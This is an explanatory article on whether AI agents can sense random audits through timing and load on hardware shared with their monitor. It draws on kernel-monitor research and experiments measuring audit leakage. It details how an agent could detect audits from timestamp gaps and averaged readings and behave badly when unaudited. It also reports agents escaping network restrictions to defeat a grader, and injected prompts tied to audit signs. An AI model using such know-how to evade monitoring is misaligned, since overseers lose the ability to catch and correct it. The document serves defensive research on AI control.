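# Whether an AI agent can sense audits through hardware it shares with its monitor

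## How a check on a shared machine can become visible

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send mail. Companies that use agents often have a second program, the monitor, check what the agent does and flag or block what looks wrong. The monitor may be a short list of rules or another language model. The model or agent being checked is called the inspectee. Checking everything costs money and time, so researchers have proposed checking a random sample instead. A secret random draw, called the audit coin, decides whether an episode of work (or a single action) is audited. The audit rate, ε, is the probability of an audit.

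When an AI agent and its monitor are co-located, meaning that they share at least part of a machine, the work of one can slow the other down. An agent that can run code can time its own code, so it might detect an audit from delays alone. Security researchers have long studied this kind of leak between ordinary programs, often with encryption keys at risk. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, that models which recognise an evaluation already threaten the validity of some audits. A timing cue could have the same effect even when audited and unaudited tasks are worded identically.

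### Before, during and after the action

An action commits when it takes effect and can no longer be withdrawn, as when an email leaves the server. A leak after that comes too late to change the action. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides human oversight of agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering, and much the same division applies to automated checks.

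OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is an example of a late check. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, reports that a language model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, covering about 99.9% of traffic. An agent could do little with a hint about that review, because its session would be over and it could already assume that it would be reviewed.

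*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), which treats the secrecy of the audit coin as a formal security property, recommends delaying the check wherever possible and gives three cases where it isn't. First, if the audit has to judge a whole run, the check must happen during the live run, because a replay would be a different run. Second, retention rules may forbid storing what the scorer reads, or the action may alter the state the scorer has to judge. Third, a gate that asks a user for permission has to determine whether it is auditing before it asks. A monitor meant to block harmful actions must also run before those actions happen.

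For checks that run while the agent is working, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring", in which the monitor never queries the agent, never changes its inputs or rewards, and writes no findings where the agent can read them. It also cautions that the agent may notice anyway. Shared hardware is one way it could, because none of these rules covers timing. A strictly silent audit changes nothing the agent can observe before commit, including how long operations take.

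### What there is to leak

The most obvious thing to hide from the agent is that a check is running. If a single coin flip decides whether the whole episode is checked, an agent that detects a sign of the check learns the result, and it can behave well in that episode and badly in others.

When a monitor scans every episode at intervals, it needs to keep the timing secret, since an agent that knows the schedule can act between scans. What the monitor examines is a third secret, and a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates why it matters. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given deficient control is then 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three. Those figures assume that the company cannot tell which eight the auditor will pick. If it could,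 it would keep those eight in order and neglect the other twelve, and the chance of detection would be zero. On a shared computer, reading through a large directory puts a different load on memory than reading a single message, so an agent that senses a check may also be able to tell what is being examined.

The monitor's existence and design need not be secret. Zhu and colleagues assume an adversary that knows the audit rule and the audit rate but not the outcome of the draw. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) supports that choice with a game-theoretic model in which hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting scrutiny. The model concerns security in general, not AI audits, but its lesson seems to apply to them too, which would mean publishing the design and keeping the draw secret.

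### Contention and the levels of sharing

When two programs need the same piece of hardware at once, one of them waits, and the resulting slowdown is called contention. Programs can also affect each other when they run at different times. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory close to the core, and a program that has just run leaves the cache changed. The next program may run slower because its own data is gone, or faster because data that both programs use is already loaded. Zhu and colleagues count a log entry that warms a cache among the side effects an agent could sense.

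A side channel leaks information through a by-product such as timing, without the sender intending it. A covert channel uses the same kind of path on purpose, with a cooperating sender and receiver. The covert sender can load the shared hardware as heavily as possible, in a rhythm agreed with the receiver. A monitor gives no such help, so the inspected agent has to distinguish the monitor's normal work from everything else running on the machine. Measuring a fast covert channel therefore proves that a path exists, but not that an audit would be detectable through it.

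How much two programs share depends on how far apart they run. From closest to furthest:

1. A core. Many processors run two threads on one core at the same moment, and these compete for almost everything, down to the arithmetic units. Programs that take turns on a core still inherit each other's innermost caches.
2. A cache. Cores on the same chip commonly share the outermost cache. Fetching data from main memory takes several times as long as fetching it from there, so a fine clock can pick up the loss of cached data.
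3. A memory controller, the circuit that queues requests to main memory. Programs with separate cores and separate caches can still meet in this queue, and a monitor that scans a lot of data lengthens it.
4. A GPU, the processor on which language models themselves usually run. Two programs on one GPU may compete for its computing units, its caches and its memory.
5. A server. Programs on separate GPUs in one box may still share the links between components, the network card, the disks and the power supply.
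6. A building. Separate servers have network switches, power and cooling in common. Any signal at this distance is likely to be faint and slow, and mixed with the load of many other machines.

Signals tend to weaken further down the list, but a heavily used memory controller may leak more than a quiet core. Programs separated at one level still share the levels below it. Zhu and colleagues studied audits that raise the total load on a machine where many episodes run together, and found that core pinning (giving each program fixed cores) only partly helps. This would be expected if pinned programs still share the outer cache and the memory controller.

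The agent also needs a clock. A language model receives text and has no direct sense of how long a step took, so it can detect a delay only from a timestamp in a tool's output or from code that measures time. Zhu and colleagues grade observers by the clock they have: none, a coarse one, one at the level of tool calls, or a fine one. Taking away code execution removes some clocks but not necessarily all.

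Removing every channel is probably unrealistic. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which is about stopping strategic agents from communicating covertly, argues that if some channels always remain and adaptive agents can stay hard to detect, security cannot generally depend on removing them all. In that case, an auditor has to know how much information still leaks.

### Why noise is weak protection

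Delays on a busy server vary for many reasons. A check that adds a few milliseconds is lost in that variation on any single reading but shows up when many readings are averaged.

Suppose that readings during a check are on average δ longer than readings without one, and that single readings scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent readings scatters by only σ/√n. Put the dividing line halfway between the two means, so that it lies δ/2 from each, and require that distance to be z times the scatter of the average:

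δ/2 = zσ/√n, which gives n = (2zσ/δ)².

With δ = 7 ms (close to the delay that Zhu and colleagues measured on their own audit gate), σ = 50 ms and z = 2, n is about 816 readings. If the noise is normally distributed, a guess based on that many readings is right about 98% of the time, even though the noise is seven times the size of the signal. Doubling σ to 100 ms raises n to about 3,265. To multiply the required readings by a hundred, a defender has to make the delays ten times as erratic, which also degrades every legitimate task on the machine.

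The formula overstates the observer's abilities in some respects. Load on a server drifts, so successive readings share part of their error and averaging them helps less than the formula assumes. The readings must also all fall under the same draw and before commit. An episode with eight hundred tool calls would look very odd, although eight hundred timings inside one program might not stand out. A bad enough clock can make an audit much harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues estimate that an observer supplying its own noisy clock would need between 10,000 and 10 million averaged probes to reach an audit distinguishability of 0.5. On this scale, 0 means that audited and unaudited episodes look the same before commit, and 1 means that they separate perfectly. By the formula above, the lower figure corresponds to noise of roughly half a second per reading. But this protection lasts only until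 the agent finds a better clock, which makes it an unreliable basis for an audit.

### Why the draw has to stay secret

A simple inspection game shows how a leak affects deterrence. The inspectee gains 1 from a violation and incurs a penalty of 10 if an audit catches it, and we assume every audit catches every violation. At an audit rate of 20%, the expected penalty is 2, which exceeds the gain and makes the violation not worthwhile. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a paper on people who game scoring rules, derives a threshold of this form for an auditor that openly commits to its audit rate. To deter a violation, the audit probability times the penalty must at least equal the gain. The paper also notes that when inspection is hidden, agents respond to the audit probability they believe in. A side channel changes that belief from one episode to the next.

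Suppose a signal, such as a slowdown, appears in 90% of audited episodes and 10% of unaudited ones. Out of 1,000 episodes, 200 are audited and 800 are not. The signal is absent in 20 of the audited episodes and 720 of the unaudited ones, so an inspectee that sees no signal has a 20/740 chance of being audited, or about 2.7%.

| What the inspectee observes | Share of episodes | Probability of an audit | Expected penalty |
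|---|---|---|---|
| No signal exists | 100% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Signal present | 26% | 69% | 6.9 |
| Signal absent | 74% | 2.7% | 0.27 |

The inspectee can now expect to gain by violating in 74% of episodes. The auditor could deter violations again by raising the penalty from 10 to at least 37, or the audit rate from 20% to 50%. Without the signal, an audit rate of 10% would have been enough. The signal also makes the audit results misleading. An inspectee that violates whenever the signal is absent does so in 740 of 1,000 episodes, but the audits find violations in only 20 of the 200 episodes they cover, so the violation rate appears to be 10% when it is actually 74%.

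Cutting the audit rate to the minimum needed for deterrence makes the signal more valuable to the inspectee. Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, proves a similar result for fake passwords that defenders plant to catch intruders: intruders have the strongest incentive to check whether a password is real when they are just confident enough to use it. In the game above, access to the signal is worth 0.54 per episode to the inspectee at an audit rate of 20%, and 0.72 at 10%, where deterrence only just holds.

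The evidence is mixed on whether language models respond to penalties as the game assumes. *Deviant Machines* (2026) says their behavior only partly fits deterrence theory. It cites a model, Mythos 5, that was more candid when told that nobody was observing it, and it argues that penalties may change the form of misconduct without ending it. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues, without assuming that the model has hidden goals, that training against detected failures can select only for avoiding detection.

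Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small open models against a flawed reward model, audited a random share of outputs with a better one, and fined outputs whose reward exceeded their real quality by too much. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% while keeping the expected fine equal increased the models' win rate with independent judges by about 4 percentage points, although simple theory predicts equal deterrence whenever audit rate times fine stays the same. Rare audits with severe fines barely beat no audits. These models learned about fines only by incurring them in training, which may be why rare ones had so little effect. Calculating expected penalties therefore helps describe incentives but poorly predicts what a particular model will do.

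Secrecy can also help when an AI system cannot be punished. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models this case with a principal that can hide whether a task is real or a test. The uncertainty leads misaligned systems to reveal themselves in some tests and to behave better in real tasks. This result also depends on the system being unable to reliably tell tests from real tasks.

### Agents that can conceal

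In the small game, an audit always finds the violation. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) drops that assumption. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for instance by rewriting a command history. The provider commits in advance to a lottery over evaluators and writes the agent's training objective, including the size of the sanctions. The agent knows the lottery's odds and does whatever is best for it under that objective. Agents come in different types, and Gans and Holden study when authorised behaviour is the best choice for every type.

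Rare random audits are provably enough to deter violations if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn before it acts whether it will be audited, and the provider can increase the sanction beyond withholding the task's reward. If an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, no sanction or audit rate deters every type of agent. Stronger auditing can also catch a smaller share of the agents that still commit violations, because they hide more.

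Shared hardware puts the condition on the draw at risk. Gans and Holden show that when the agent can learn the draw at some private cost, the audit rate has a floor that no increase in the sanction will lower. In the small game, suppose the inspectee can learn the coin exactly at a cost c, and then violates only when there is no audit. It is never penalized, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect its expected profit, which is (1 − ε) × 1 − c. This is positive unless ε is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the auditor has to audit 90% of episodes. If the agent can learn the coin just by timing a few operations, c is close to zero and the auditor has to audit nearly every episode. A noisy signal is less damaging because a large enough penalty can still deter violations. But averaging makes noisy signals more accurate, and at the 98% accuracy of the 816 readings above, the penalty needed at a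 20% audit rate is already about 173.

These theorems are about an agent that responds to its objective exactly as written, and Gans and Holden note that a nominal sanction need not change how a real agent ranks its actions. They compare the model with an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Many already had the answers they were supposed to find, but they kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had got them and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader performed no such check. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the evidence of the main violation withstood the observed attempts to alter it, but the sanction was too small, since an agent could lose no more than the credit for the task, and the draw came too early,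 since agents could gain by learning about a grader fixed in advance. Those agents looked for credentials to find out how the scorer worked, and nothing in the account involves hardware timing.

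## Security monitors on phone processors

Shared hardware exposed security checks before there were AI agents to audit. Some of the best-documented cases come from phone processors, where the monitor guards the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who takes over the kernel can switch off any security program that runs under it, so phone makers wanted a monitor that the kernel couldn't reach.

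TrustZone, a feature of processors designed by the chip company ARM, makes such a monitor possible. It divides the chip into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small amount of trusted code. Code in the secure world can read the normal world's memory, but not the other way round. Each core switches between the worlds independently. When a check is due, a timer that only the secure world can set switches a core to the secure world, and the ordinary operating system cannot prevent it.

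By 2016 Samsung was using two kinds of monitor on its phones. Periodic Kernel Measurement, as Samsung Knox (2016) describes it, checks the kernel for changes at intervals and alerts the user if it finds one. Samsung Knox's *Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP)* (2016) describes a monitor that must approve certain sensitive kernel operations before they take effect. It presents RKP as a complement to the periodic checks, which have "limited effectiveness" against attacks that hide their traces between checks. Because RKP checks these operations whenever the kernel attempts them, attackers have no schedule to discover. However, RKP protects only the operations on its list, and Wan (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Security Mechanisms on ARM-Based Multi-Core Processors*, points out that nobody can be sure such a list is complete. Periodic checks are still needed to find attacks that RKP misses.

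### A check as a missing core

On a chip with one core, a periodic check freezes the whole ordinary system, so the system can't react. The freeze also makes the user's music stutter, which Wan gives as a reason phone makers did not widely adopt such checks. A chip with several cores avoids the stutter because one core enters the secure world to inspect memory while the rest keep running. The drawback is that the ordinary system loses a core for as long as the check lasts and, because it is still running on the others, could notice and react.

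*Hypervisor Introspection* (Wang, Estrada and colleagues, 2015) showed that software inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a real one's hardware) can tell when a monitor outside it performs a check. *SATIN* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) showed that malicious software on a multi-core TrustZone chip can notice a check and remove its own traces before the monitor reaches them.

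A check that freezes everything can also be detected, but too late for the inspectee to escape that check. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, studied small single-core chips whose operating systems keep time by counting regular ticks. During an uninterruptible check, the operating system can't count ticks, and the hardware records only one of those it misses. If the check lasts A and the ticks are T apart, with A longer than T, the system loses A/T − 1 ticks on average. With ticks 0.1 ms apart, one integrity check of 256 KB of memory left the clock 238 ms behind on one operating system and 202 ms behind on another, a loss of more than 2,000 ticks on each.

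In the repair, the secure world measures the elapsed time and adds the missing ticks to the ordinary system's clock before that system resumes. This serves its intended purpose of keeping motors and other controlled equipment on schedule. It doesn't hide the check, because a clock that jumps forward by a fifth of a second shows that something happened.

### SATIN: finishing before the inspectee can react

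SATIN, the defence that Wan and colleagues proposed, doesn't try to hide checks. It makes each one so short that noticing it is of no use. Malicious software that wants to escape has to do two things after a check begins: notice it, and restore whatever it had changed in the kernel. The monitor has to switch a core into the secure world and then read the memory. In the worst case for the monitor, the altered byte is the last one it reads, so it must get through the whole region first:

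t_switch + S × r < t_notice + t_restore

Here S is the size of the region in bytes and r is the time the monitor needs to read and verify one byte. Solving for S gives the largest region that a single check may cover:

S < (t_notice + t_restore − t_switch) / r

Wan measured these times on a Juno r1, an ARM development board with four slower cores and two faster ones. Switching took at most 0.0036 ms. The test software needed up to 2 ms to notice a check and 6.13 ms to restore the eight bytes it had altered. On a fast core, the monitor took at least 6.67 nanoseconds to check each byte. The limit is therefore (2 + 6.13 − 0.0036) ms divided by 6.67 ns per byte, or about 1.22 million bytes.

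The board's kernel occupies 11.9 million bytes. Reading it all in one pass would take about 79 ms, but the alteration would be gone after 8 ms, when the monitor had read only a tenth of the kernel. SATIN therefore divides the kernel into 19 regions of 431,360 to 876,616 bytes each. A fast core checks the largest in about 5.8 ms, more than 2 ms before the alteration would be gone.

That margin disappears on the slower cores. They average 10.7 ns per byte, so the largest region takes about 9.4 ms, longer than the 8.13 ms available. Wan calculated the limit from the fastest monitor and the slowest restoration. Favouring the monitor is cautious when showing that unprotected checks fail, but a defender setting a safe limit should assume the reverse. With the slow core's average speed, the fast core's average restoration time of 4.96 ms, and the same 2 ms for noticing, the limit drops to about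 650,000 bytes. Nineteen equal regions would just fit under that limit, but SATIN's regions are unequal because Wan kept each section of the kernel whole.

The inequality also depends heavily on restoration time, which the defender doesn't control and which accounts for three quarters of the time available to the monitor. If an alteration could be undone instantly, only the 2 ms for noticing would remain, and even on a fast core a region could be no larger than about 300,000 bytes.

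SATIN uses randomness to keep the inspected software from preparing for a check. Each check covers a randomly chosen region, on a randomly chosen core, after a random delay. Choosing the core at random also lengthens the time the software needs to notice a check. Wan and colleagues put that time at about 0.5 ms when the software has to watch one core and about 2 ms when it has to watch several. The secure world keeps the list of upcoming wake-up times in its own memory. Having one core wake the next would have been simpler, but the ordinary system could have observed the order.

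Some of SATIN's randomness is weaker than it could be. The gap between checks varies from zero to twice a base period, so a check becomes more likely as time passes since the last one. Drawing the gaps from an exponential distribution would avoid this, because the chance of a check in the next second would always be the same. SATIN also picks regions without repetition until it has covered them all. This guarantees complete coverage, but a region that has just been checked won't be checked again until the next round. The inspectee can exploit this only if it can tell which region a check covered.

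### What the prototype caught

Wan ran SATIN on the Juno board against software that had altered one entry in the kernel's table of system calls (the services that programs request from the operating system). The monitor made 190 checks, enough to cover the whole kernel ten times, and caught the alteration all ten times it inspected the altered region. The software detected all 190 checks with no false alarms and tried to restore the entry whenever the monitor was inspecting that region, but it was too late each time.

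Ten catches in ten attempts is a small sample, statistically compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 74%. The result also does not show that every region was short enough, because a check that overruns the limit still succeeds if it reaches the altered bytes early.

On a standard set of benchmarks, SATIN slowed the ordinary system by only 0.711% on average when one copy of each program ran and by 0.848% when six copies ran at once. The two largest slowdowns were 3.6% for copying files in small blocks and 3.9% for switching between tasks.

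Because its checks are short, SATIN takes about 152 seconds to cover the whole kernel, and it checks each region once in that time. An alteration that lasts 15 seconds has about a 10% chance of coinciding with a check of its region, and one that lasts a second has less than a 1% chance. Wan designed SATIN for attackers who want to stay on a device for a long time, such as someone recording every keystroke, and a slow pass is good enough against them.

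How much a fast check helps against an AI agent would depend largely on what the violation leaves behind. An agent that plants a back door in a program has to leave it there, so a fast check could find it before the agent removed it. Sending an email takes only a moment and leaves nothing to clean up. An agent that noticed a check could wait for it to end before sending the email, however short the check was.

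### iCORE and SeCore: a monitor that never stops

Another approach is to keep at least one core in the secure world permanently, so that the check has no start or end. *SeCore* (Zhang, Ngabonziza and colleagues, 2018) proposed this, and *iCORE* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2019) developed and measured it. Both prototypes ran on HiKey boards with eight identical cores.

When the device starts up, every core normally passes through the secure world and then joins the ordinary system. In iCORE, the last core stays in the secure world. Linux waits for it until a time limit expires, then continues with seven cores. Before any attacker could have gained access, the reserved core computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the part of the kernel that should never change. It then recomputes the hash continuously and reports any difference. When Zhang and colleagues used a program with full privileges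 to tamper with the protected memory, iCORE detected every modification.

In terms of the audit coin, the audit rate is 1 and there is no draw to leak. The ordinary system lists only seven cores, which reveals that one is missing but not when a check will happen. The loop is also much faster than SATIN's rounds. At the speed Wan measured on the same type of core, though with a simpler hash, a pass over iCORE's 13 MB would take roughly 0.14 seconds, compared with SATIN's 152. The checks are frequent rather than strictly continuous, so very brief alterations could still go undetected between two readings of the same byte.

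Zhang and colleagues compared the seven-core system with the original eight-core one on eight benchmark programs. Here are four of the results, including the extremes:

| Benchmark | Slowdown when iCORE checks 13 MB | Slowdown when it checks 12 KB |
|---|---|---|
| deepsjeng | 1.17% | 1.01% |
| leela | 1.92% | 0.73% |
| xz | 3.95% | 2.64% |
| xalancbmk | 12.50% | 2.79% |

Giving up one core in eight removes 12.5% of the chip's computing capacity. Most of the slowdowns are far smaller, presumably because the benchmarks didn't need all eight cores. A fully loaded device would probably slow down more. SeCore's overhead is reported as negligible, without a figure.

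### What a permanent core still shares

The table also contains evidence that running the monitor on its own core doesn't fully separate it from the inspectee. The system has lost one core in both columns, which differ only in how much memory the monitor reads. For xalancbmk, a program that uses the cache and memory heavily, reading 13 MB instead of 12 KB lowers performance by another 9.7 percentage points. For the other seven benchmarks, the difference is between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

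Zhang and colleagues explain that the reserved core shares the outer cache and the path to main memory with the other seven. They still conclude that the ordinary system cannot detect iCORE, but their test, which looked at the operating system's list of cores, can't rule out a timing signal. Their benchmarks suggest that a program sensitive to memory delays could at least distinguish a monitor that reads a lot from one that reads little. They don't establish that the program could follow the monitor's loop from moment to moment and work out which part of the kernel it was reading. *TruSense*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, found that contention for TrustZone's shared caches can reveal secret information from the secure world, so the risk is more than theoretical.

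A permanent monitor therefore hides its timing only while its load stays steady. If it read more memory when something looked suspicious, the extra load could reveal the closer inspection. An AI monitor running on dedicated cores would have the same weakness. Reading memory at a constant rate would help, and so would reading regions in random order.

SATIN, iCORE and SeCore all rely on a clean start-up and on a secure world that attackers haven't broken into. They also protect only memory that should never change, because a monitor can verify it by comparing two hashes. Kernel data that changes in normal use is much harder to check, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work. An agent's actions are harder still, because there is no stored hash of the email it should have sent. Always-on checking is also much less practical for agents than for kernels, because running a language model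 takes far more computation than hashing 13 MB.

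## Measured audit delays in a language-model agent

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured whether an AI agent can tell that a check is under way. They built a monitor for an agent that handles e-mail, calendars and files, added a silent audit to some episodes, and recorded what the agent could observe with and without it. The audit left no trace in the text that the agent received, but it did leave one in the timing and, on a machine running many agents, in the total load.

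### The monitor and its extra work

The agent worked in a simulated workspace from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for prompt injection. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in data an agent will read, such as an incoming e-mail. The first version of the workspace had 24 tools and 40 user tasks.

The monitor sits between the agent and its tools. It labels each piece of data by how confidential it is and how much its source can be trusted. When the agent tries to do something with an outside effect, such as sending an e-mail or creating a calendar entry, the monitor gathers all the data the action depends on. A small classifier then predicts whether that data may go to that destination, and the action goes ahead only if the answer is clearly yes. The classifier uses word frequencies rather than a language model, so it decides in milliseconds.

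All of this happens in every episode. In audited episodes, before the action commits, the monitor also traces the dependencies again, this time over everything the agent has read, scores them with the same classifier, and writes an entry to a separate audit log. These extra steps don't change the monitor's decision or its reply to the agent. Zhu and colleagues didn't time the steps individually, so part of the delay they found may come from writing the log.

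### A thousand pairs

Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair started from an identical state, one with the audit and one without, in random order. Pairing prevented differences between tasks from blurring the effect of the audit, as they would if audited and unaudited episodes were taken from everyday use. The episodes used six fixed sequences of tool calls. Three sequences ended in calendar changes that the monitor permits. The other three read a security e-mail and then attempted an action that the monitor refuses: sending an external e-mail, sending an internal e-mail or creating a file. A script issued the calls, so variation in a language model's output could not affect the results.

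Only the audit coin differs within a pair, which means that any consistent difference comes from the audit. A real agent never sees both halves of a pair, though. It sees one run and has to guess. To estimate how good that guess could be, the experiment trained a classifier on some runs and tested it on others. If the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on audited runs and on unaudited runs) is a, then:

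D_A ≥ 2a − 1

The bound is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing (a = 0.5) and 1 when it is perfectly accurate. It is a lower bound because a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

### What leaked, and through which clock

The audit did not change the decision or the first 400 characters of the response in any of the 1,000 pairs. Zhu and colleagues did not record the rest of the response. Permitted and refused actions each had about 500 pairs, and finding no differences in that many is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, so they put D_A for content at no more than 0.006 for each group. The limit rises to 0.028 if it must hold for all six sequences at once, because each has only about 167 pairs.

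The monitor's response times leaked a lot of information about whether an audit was running. The audit added 6.8 ms to the median response time, roughly doubling it. With a fine-grained clock on the monitor, the classifier reached a D_A of 0.77 (at least 0.73, allowing for sampling error), which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 88.5%.

An agent doesn't normally have a stopwatch on its monitor. In this workspace it didn't need one, because tool results state when an item was last modified, to the microsecond. The monitor's work falls between one action and the next, so the gap between two such timestamps includes it. Zhu and colleagues tested this in two further runs of 1,000 pairs:

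| Run | Median gap with an audit | Median gap without one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.0 ms | 0.95 ms |
| Second | 7.1 ms | 0.22 ms |

A single gap was enough to separate audited from unaudited episodes with a D_A of at least 0.99 across runs, even though the size of the gap varied. The separation was probably cleaner than the main experiment's 0.77 because these runs repeated one sequence of two file creations, whereas that experiment mixed six sequences that may have had different normal speeds.

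The timestamps in this test came from tools running in the same process as the monitor. A remote service would add network delays and use its own clock. Zhu and colleagues point out that Slack's timestamps go down to the microsecond and those of Gmail and Google Drive to the millisecond, fine enough to show a gap of about 10 ms. Slack's resolution may be less useful than it looks, because the last digits may be there partly to tell messages apart. The documentation for Slack's *message event* describes the timestamp as unique within its channel, and the six decimal places in the sample timestamp are 000005.

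### How large the delay is, and who controls it

Users of the agent would not notice an audit delay of 6.8 ms. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which presents a model that reviews each of an agent's steps, reports tests in which the agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step. The audit would add less than 0.2% to that time, so an operator who looked only at overall speed would conclude that the audit had no effect.

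Audits that use a language model are far slower. The reviewer in *SAFETY SENTRY* took 1.57 seconds per step, and a simpler one, Llama Guard, took 0.15 seconds. *StepGuard* (2026) reports about 0.6 seconds per call for its own guard model on AgentDojo. These delays are between 22 and 230 times as long as the delay Zhu and colleagues measured. If the guard checks every step, an agent can't infer anything about a random draw from the delays, because every step is equally slow. The guard would be very easy to detect if it ran only on a random sample of steps before the action committed.

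The design in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Rules decide most cases in under 10 ms, and a language-model judge, which takes 1.2 seconds, reviews only 3.1% of action decisions. Because the rules select those cases rather than sampling them at random, a long pause would suggest to the agent that its action had looked doubtful. By the averaging formula given earlier, the agent could detect a 1.2-second delay from a single reading with about 98% accuracy, unless the noise exceeds 0.3 seconds.

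The length of the delay also depends partly on how much the agent has read, because the audit goes back over all of it. On the refused external e-mail, the median gap grew from 10 ms to 58 ms when the agent had read 32 more items, while the decision and the response stayed the same. A delay 5.8 times as long can be detected against the same noise with about 1/34 as many measurements. Extra reading also undermines the obvious fix, which is to hold every response until a fixed time. That lowered D_A to about 0.07 in the timestamp test, but with enough extra reading, the audited episodes overran the limit while the unaudited ones did not, and D_A was 0.91 or more.

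All of these figures describe a monitor that Zhu and colleagues designed, which causes a delay because it repeats work before the action commits. An audit that does no extra work before that point would not cause this delay. They also tried a second system, CaMeL, which *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes as separating privileged planning from the processing of untrusted data. An audited CaMeL episode evaluated the security policy a second time without changing anything. Across 128 paired checks, the lower bound on D_A was 0.19.

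That test provides only weak evidence. The 128 checks came from only 12 tasks, and one task supplied 34 of them, so they are not independent. Treating tasks as the units gives a bound of 0.17, with an interval from 0 to 0.56, which is compatible with no leak. Most of the checks took less than a microsecond because they had nothing to do, and 15 of the 24 runs crashed. It is therefore still unclear whether other monitors leak as much as the first one.

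### Many agents on one machine

The delay described so far occurs because an agent waits for its own audit, even when nothing else is running. Contention with the audits of other agents on the same machine adds a second delay.

Sensing a neighbour's audit is harmless in itself, because each episode has its own independent audit draw. But an agent's own audit also adds to the machine's total load, so an agent that can measure that load can infer its own draw, with the other agents' audits as noise.

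Zhu and colleagues ran 2, 5, 10 or 20 workers side by side on a machine with two cores. Each worker handled one episode at a time and had a 20% chance of an audit. They used the time the whole batch took to finish as the signal, and assumed that an agent could read it before its action committed. They ran 300 batches for each setting.

They also calculated what would happen if the batch time revealed exactly how many of the episodes had an audit. With two workers, a count of zero or two shows which episodes were audited, and only a count of one leaves any doubt. Larger batches make it harder to tell which episodes were audited, but the protection grows slowly. D_A is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of workers, so quadrupling the batch only halves it.

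The measured values of D_A in this table are lower bounds:

| Workers | Exact count visible (calculated) | Measured, same cores | Measured, audits on a separate core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

These signals are much weaker than the timestamps. A D_A of 0.43 means a balanced accuracy of 71.5%, and 0.18 means 59%. But in the larger batches, the measured values come close to the calculated ones, so natural hardware variation hid very little. Each agent's protection came mostly from uncertainty about the other agents' draws.

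The figures combine contention with the direct delay of any audited episode, because a batch finishes when its slowest episode does. With two workers on two cores, an audit could lengthen the batch even if the workers never competed for anything.

For the last column, Zhu and colleagues put the workers on one core and the audits on the other. This roughly halved the effect of an audit on the batch time, from 5.6–7.8 ms to 2.7–4.3 ms. They attribute the remaining leak to the cache and memory bandwidth that the two cores still shared. The reserved core in the iCORE phone monitor showed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much the cache and memory bandwidth each contribute.

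The comparison is rough in other ways. With five workers, the bound rose after the separation, which is more likely to be noise or a result of running five workers on one core than a real effect of isolation. With 10 or more workers, the machine's two cores were heavily overloaded. Zhu and colleagues call the contrast "indicative only".

Even a weak signal can weaken deterrence. Suppose the inspection game from earlier has a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and an audit rate of 20%, and the signal is equally reliable for audited and unaudited episodes. At a D_A of 0.43, an inspectee that sees no sign of an audit faces a 9.1% chance of one. The expected penalty is then 0.91, which is less than the gain, so the inspectee gains on average by committing a violation. At a D_A of 0.33, the chance is 11.2% and the expected penalty is 1.12, so it no longer does. In this example, moving audits to another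 core would have been just enough to deter a violation, but lower bounds from a two-core machine are too uncertain to rely on for a margin that small.

### What real models did with a sign of an audit

These measurements show what an agent could observe. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether language models act on it. The models had no reason of their own to avoid an audit. An attacker gave them one through injected text, asking for something harmful and, in most conditions, making the request depend on a sign of an audit. Nothing blocked the harmful action, so every attempt counted as a violation.

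The main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, was tested on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. That is more than the original AgentDojo had, probably because the AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* added attacker goals for this workspace. In a first pass with no sign of an audit, 136 attacks succeeded. Those 136 cases were then run twice, once with the sign hidden and once with it visible. One condition used only 111 of them, because the other 25 had been used to choose its wording.

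| Sign of an audit | What the injected text depended on | Attack rate, sign hidden | Attack rate, sign visible | p (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written notice | The notice | 67.6% | 54.4% | 0.003 |
| Written notice | Nothing | 83.1% | 75.7% | 0.041 |
| An extra tool | The tool | 75.0% | 76.5% | 0.82 |
| Unspecified | Monitoring in general | 68.5% | 67.6% | 1.0 |
| Reported delay | The delay | 71.3% | 64.7% | 0.093 |

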